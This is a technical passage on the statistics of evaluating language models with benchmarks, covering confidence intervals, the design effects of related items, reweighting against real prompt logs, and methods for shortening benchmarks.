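Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, tested whether choosing benchmark questions that resemble real queries gives a better ranking of models. They extracted about two million user queries from web pages and, for each query in a sample, selected the closest question by embedding similarity from a pool of existing benchmarks. They compared the resulting ranking with the one on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the 4,000 selected questions and 0.96 for a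 harder subset of 1,000, higher than for any existing benchmark they examined.

The choice of individual questions seems to have mattered, not just the mix of benchmarks they came from. When Ni and colleagues kept the number of questions from each benchmark unchanged but chose the questions at random, the correlation was much lower, and only slightly better than when they took equal numbers from every benchmark.

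Closeness to real queries poorly predicted which existing benchmarks ranked models well. BoolQ takes its questions from Google searches, and its subjects overlap heavily with those of real queries, yet its correlation with Chatbot Arena was only 0.37. GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, had a correlation of 0.78. The easy and hard versions of ARC cover similar subjects but had clearly different correlations, and Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty is the likely reason. A narrow test can rank models well if it is hard enough to separate them and the models that do well on it are also good at other things.

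The selected questions are also much shorter than real prompts. They average 23 tokens, plus a short passage in some cases, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports an average of 499 for the prompts in WildBench. Matching by embedding brought the topics closer to real use, and the ranking was still good even though the lengths remained far apart.

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the models differ greatly in ability, as they did here. Among the best models, the benchmark's ranking matched Chatbot Arena's less closely. GPT-4o had the highest Arena rating in late May 2024, at 1287, but it scored 87.9% on the 4,000 questions, behind GPT-4 Turbo (88.8%) and Claude 3 Opus (88.1%), whose ratings were 1256 and 1248. Those differences in score are small enough to be chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the second-highest rating, 1258, but scored 84.2%, the same as Mistral Large, which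 was rated about 100 points lower.

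## How far can results from a small benchmark be generalised?

Good test items are expensive, so many benchmarks are small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites AIME, with 15 problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions. The 510 contracts in CUAD, a legal benchmark, cost an estimated $2 million to label.

A score on a small benchmark has a large sampling error, because another draw of items from Q could easily have given a different score. This error shrinks as the benchmark grows. If Q differs from P, the score may also be unrepresentative of real use, and adding more items from Q does not correct this.

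### Standard errors and intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. If a model answers a share p̂ of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 70% on 100 items, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 61% to 79%. With 10,000 items, it would run from 69.1% to 70.9%. Both intervals are for the model's accuracy under Q. If the model would get only 50% of real users' prompts right, the larger benchmark would still give an estimate near 70%, with a narrower interval.

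The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues tested this interval on simulated models whose true accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

The interval is less reliable than that average suggests when a model's true accuracy is close to 100%. It contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time for a model whose true accuracy is 70%, but only about 87% of the time for one at 98%, because the latter has a 13% chance of getting all 100 questions right. When that happens, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the items, has the same problem, since every resample of 100 right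 answers also scores 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 70 right answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60.4% to 78.1% and the normal approximation gives 61.0% to 79.0%, so the choice of method hardly matters. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%, which is much more sensible than the normal approximation's interval with no width.

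Small benchmarks are even less useful for comparing models. Giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one helps, because hard questions tend to lower both scores. Even so, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time would take about 969 questions. With 100 questions, the smallest difference detectable at that rate is 9.3 points by the same formula. These figures apply when there is no randomness in the models' answers. If each model gives one randomly sampled answer per question, the smallest detectable difference with 100 questions could be 18.7 points. Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise from random sampling, but not the noise from having only 100 questions.

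### Families of related items

The formula for the standard error assumes that the items are independent, but benchmarks often contain families of items, such as ten questions about one passage. Suppose that every family has m items, and that the scores of two items from the same family have a correlation of ρ. If one item's score has variance σ², the variance of a family's total is

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

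The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation multiplies the variance. With families of ten items and ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9. A benchmark of 100 items then gives about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the standard error of a 70% score rises from 4.6 to 6.3 points. If ρ were 1, the 100 items would give as much information as ten independent ones.

A correlation of 0.1 between items is hard to notice. If a model scores 70%, it would get two independent items both right 49% of the time, compared with 51.1% if the items had a correlation of 0.1.

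Real benchmarks can have much larger design effects. Miller measured one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, and the 9,622 questions gave the same precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect using the templates of GSM-Symbolic. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from between 10 and 100 templates and scored a small mathematics model on each draw. The table shows how much the scores varied and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the model's score on the full pool of problems.

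| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval | Interval from resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, one problem each | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, two each | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, five each | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, ten each | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

With only ten templates, the ordinary interval contained the true value about half the time. Resampling whole templates, as Długosz and colleagues did, works poorly when there are few of them. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories. When 40 tasks were drawn from two of these, an interval from resampling repositories contained the true value 53% of the time. When all 40 came from one repository, it never did, because there was no other repository to resample.

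Qiu solves this by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. When the ordinary interval's width was multiplied by the square root of the design effect, the interval contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic draws. For planning an evaluation on SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most SWE-bench systems, so an estimate from other systems may not suit an unusual one.

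The simple formula also underestimated how much more scores varied with ten templates than with 100. It predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.77 times as large, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The draws of 100 templates used much of the available pool, which made their scores unusually stable. Accounting for this raised the prediction to 3.49.

Some groupings affect scores without adding to the sampling error. Qiu grouped the problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty. The formula predicted the spread of scores quite well when the mix of groups varied between draws. When every draw had the same mix, the ordinary interval was right 99% of the time. If a benchmark's design fixes the number of algebra problems, the difficulty of algebra does not make the benchmark's score a less certain estimate of performance on that mix.

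The effective sample size helps estimate the spread of a score, but it isn't a count of real trials. Kaur warns against using it in exact formulas for binomial data, which need whole numbers of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model for families. The unit being counted also has to be clear. Anthropic's Claude 2 model card reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times. The card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so we can't calculate the harm rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

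### Using embeddings to find families

Some benchmarks label the template or passage behind each item. For others, a search for near-duplicates can suggest which items belong together. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) embedded each question with its answer options and linked pairs whose cosine distance was below a threshold they set separately for each benchmark. They then removed a random half of each cluster, which amounted to 3.3% of MMLU, 8.9% of CommonsenseQA and 12.6% of ARC, so roughly twice those shares of the items were in clusters.

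Embeddings also make mistakes at this task. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces RedundantQA, a test in which each question comes with two paraphrases and two lookalikes that have different answers. For "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?", one lookalike is "What process stores glucose in cells?" Embeddings from the small encoder MiniLM identified 54.1% of the paraphrases but also flagged 21.1% of the lookalikes. Counting shared word pairs identified 4.5% of the paraphrases and flagged 53.7% of the lookalikes.

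The researchers also clustered the questions using each measure and compared the clusters with the questions' actual subjects. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Measure of similarity | RedundantQA | High-school subjects in MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word pairs | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| BERTScore, which matches individual tokens | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Embeddings, gte-Qwen2 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
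| Embeddings, MiniLM | 55.8 | 47.4 |
| Similarity of a model's predictions | 60.4 | 55.4 |

The embeddings partly recovered the subjects, but the token and word-pair measures failed almost completely. This is consistent with the earlier result that word counts can compare whole collections almost as well as embeddings can. Two short questions on the same subject may have no word pairs in common, but 100 questions on that subject will repeat a lot of its vocabulary.

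The last row shows the researchers' own measure, which treats two items as similar if a model assigns similar next-token probabilities as it works through their correct answers. RedundantQA may favour this measure because, in the examples, a question and its paraphrases have the same four answer options.

Similar questions don't necessarily have correlated scores. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) examines this on four benchmarks, with between 8 and 14 models on each. Similarity between prompts helped to explain similarity in performance only for news summaries. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, similarity between prompts was unrelated to similarity in performance, but similarity between people's explanations of why a model had failed was related to it. For example, two questions about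 different subjects may both require the same subtraction.

It therefore makes sense to use embeddings to propose families and the scores to estimate ρ. For each pair of items in the same family, we subtract the average score from both scores and multiply the results. The mean of these products, divided by p̂(1 − p̂), is a simple estimate of ρ. The estimate is very noisy with only a few families, and Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15.

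### Reweighting a benchmark

Suppose that 80% of a benchmark's items are short and 20% are long, while in the reference corpus 40% are short and 60% are long. A model gets 80% of the short items right and 30% of the long ones. Its benchmark score is 70%, but with the reference mix it would be

$$0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.3=0.50$$

The weights, which are again the reference shares divided by the benchmark's, are 0.5 for short items and 3 for long ones. Weighting costs precision. With weights w_i, the effective sample size is

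$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 80 of a benchmark's 100 items have a weight of 0.5 and the 20 long items have a weight of 3, the effective size is 100²/(20 + 180) = 50. If the items also came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective size would be only about 26, and the 20 long items might come from just two families.

The effective size is a rule of thumb, and implies a standard error of about 7.1 points for a score of 50%. Here we can calculate the standard error directly, because we know the accuracy in each group:

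$$\sqrt{0.4^2\times\frac{0.8\times0.2}{80}+0.6^2\times\frac{0.3\times0.7}{20}}=0.064$$

The standard error is 6.4 points, which gives an interval of about 37% to 63%. The long items account for 92% of the variance, so adding 80 more short items would lower the standard error only to 6.3 points, while adding 20 more long ones would lower it to 4.7. Comparing the benchmark with the reference corpus can therefore show which items are worth writing next, even if nobody uses the comparison to adjust the score.

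The calculation assumes that accuracy within each length group is the same in the reference corpus as in the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark's long items are well-edited articles, while users paste in untidy email threads, on which the model's accuracy is 20%. The true score would then be 44%, not 50%, and the error would not show up in the weights or the interval. Narrower length groups make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer items in each group.

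Reweighting can also make a score more precise if the groups differ greatly in difficulty. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks by first choosing repositories with equal probability, the average score was 3 to 4 points too low. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of this bias and lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary random sample of 40.

### Rankings under random weights

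Ailem and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights can affect rankings, using models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They randomly reweighted each benchmark 100,000 times. Scores varied by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks, and the top two models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings.

The variation in these results is about what we would expect from sampling error. Weights drawn this way are unrelated to the content of the prompts or to any reference corpus. For a model with 70% accuracy on 1,200 prompts, they produce scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the same as the ordinary standard error. The highest and lowest of 100,000 such scores would typically be over 11 points apart. The frequent swaps on ANLI therefore mean that the top two models were effectively tied.

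The same researchers also grouped prompts that models tended to get right or wrong together, then weighted each prompt by its position in its group. Some models moved five places in the ranking. These changes depend more on what the benchmark contains, but one weighting scheme kept only one prompt per group, so some of the movement may have come from the smaller sample. Ailem and colleagues note that the right weights depend on the application, and a reference corpus is one way to choose them.

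### When an average hides uneven performance

Without a reference corpus, we can still ask whether an average represents a benchmark's different parts. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called HARMONY for this. If part i contains a share w_i of the items and the model's accuracy on it is a_i, then

$$p_i\propto w_i\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right),\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i$$

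where μ is the overall accuracy, k is the number of parts, and b depends on how widely the accuracies are spread. H is 1 when the values of p_i are equal, and falls towards 0 when one part dominates.

In the reweighting example, HARMONY is 0.39, which is low enough to justify caution about the 70% average. But HARMONY can mislead in simple cases. If the model had 70% accuracy on both short and long items, the mix would not affect its average, yet HARMONY would be 0.72 because the groups differ in size. If the groups were equal in size and the accuracies were 80% and 30%, HARMONY would be a perfect 1, because both accuracies are the same distance from the average. Reporting each group's accuracy avoids both problems, and the researchers intend HARMONY to accompany such a breakdown, not replace it.

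One study measured HARMONY for 36 models on 19 benchmarks, then removed items that were too similar to others. Scores stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. This difference may be partly due to how much was removed, which was as little as 5% of a high-HARMONY benchmark and up to half of a low-HARMONY one.

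### Deliberately shortened benchmarks

Some researchers shrink benchmarks to save computation. Gupta and colleagues' SMART filtering removes near-duplicates, items that models can answer without seeing the question, and most of the items that seven leading open models all answered correctly with high confidence. It cut the size of three benchmarks by 48% on average and barely changed the ranking of 11 models.

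The filtered score is not an estimate of the original one. On ARC, filtering lowered Qwen2-72B's score from 93.9% to 83.0% and Gemma-7B's from 73.8% to 53.1%. The shorter test still separates strong models about as well as the original, because questions that they all get right do little to separate them. Qwen2-72B's lead over Gemma-2-27B grew from 1.4 points to 4.2, while the standard error of its score grew from 0.4 to 1.1.

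The easy items that the filter removed can still separate weaker models. The published scores imply that Gemma-7B got about 17% of the removed ARC items wrong, and Qwen-7B-Chat about 13%. Qwen-7B-Chat was ahead by 2.6 points on the full benchmark but behind by 1.3 on the filtered one. The filtered lead is small enough to be chance, but the filter discarded evidence about these two models. Six of the 11 models compared were also used to choose the items, so the stable ranking is not a strong test of how the filter would work for new models. Gupta and colleagues keep a random 10% of the easy items in case a future model fails on them.

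Other methods try to predict the full score from a small subset. tinyBenchmarks (2024) builds on item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. It uses earlier models' right and wrong answers to estimate what each item requires, then estimates a new model's abilities from its answers to a few items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) continues this work. It compares a model's responses with those of earlier models and can predict scores from just one or eight queries per task.

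Predictions from a small benchmark depend on the new model having similar strengths and weaknesses to earlier models. Suppose that one item represents 50 others because earlier models got either nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong. A new model that can solve 30 of the 50 will appear to solve all or none. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found only moderate agreement about which items are alike, even between models from the same family. The average correlation was 0.58, and on the reasoning benchmark StrategyQA it was 0.24.

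A fair test of a prediction method should use models that were left out when the method was built, either whole families or the newest and strongest ones. A simple random sample needs more questions to reach the same precision, but its standard error doesn't depend on how earlier models behaved.

### Noise in the distance itself

A small benchmark gives a noisy estimate of its distance from a reference corpus, and for many measures the estimate is too high on average. For a benchmark of 100 items with an average cosine similarity of 0.4 between items, sampling error adds about 0.006 on average to the linear-kernel MMD². A small benchmark can therefore look further from the corpus than a large one drawn from the same distribution.

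Bootstrapping can estimate the noise and this bias. Each of 1,000 repetitions involves drawing as many items as the benchmark contains, with replacement, doing the same for the reference corpus, and recomputing the distance. If the items come in families, the resampling should draw whole families, and if a few users wrote many of the prompts in a log, it should draw whole users.

Resampling adds the same bias again, so the middle 95% of the resulting distances gives an interval that is too high. Suppose the measured MMD² between the 100 items and a very large log is 0.010. The resampled distances will average about 0.016, but the best estimate of the true distance is 0.004. A simple correction is to subtract each resampled distance from twice the measured one, which centres the results on 2 × 0.010 − 0.016 = 0.004, and then take the middle 95% of the results. This interval is unreliable if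 the true distance may be zero, and a permutation test is then a better way to check for a difference.

Some measures need a different resampling procedure. For nearest-neighbour scores, it is better to keep the corpus fixed and resample only the benchmark's items. A resample of a large corpus leaves out about 37% of its texts, so many items would lose their nearest neighbour and appear less similar to the corpus than they are. For a classifier two-sample test, the texts have to be split into training and test sets before any resampling, so that copies of one text don't end up in both.

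A resampling test of which of two benchmarks is closer to a prompt log works better if each round draws equal-sized samples from both benchmarks and compares them with the same resample of the log, because this cancels some of the noise from the log. Kaur gives no uncertainty intervals for the distances between safety benchmarks and ordinary chats, so we can't tell whether one benchmark is really closer than another.

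Noise in the reference corpus also affects the reweighted score, though often not by much. If the 60% share of long prompts in the earlier example came from a random sample of 200 prompts, its standard error would be 3.5 points. Each point of error in the share moves the reweighted score by half a point, which adds about 1.7 points of error. Combining this with the 6.4 points from the benchmark itself gives a total standard error of 6.6 points. Adding 20 long test items would reduce that total a good deal, but labelling thousands more prompts would reduce it by at most 0.2 points.
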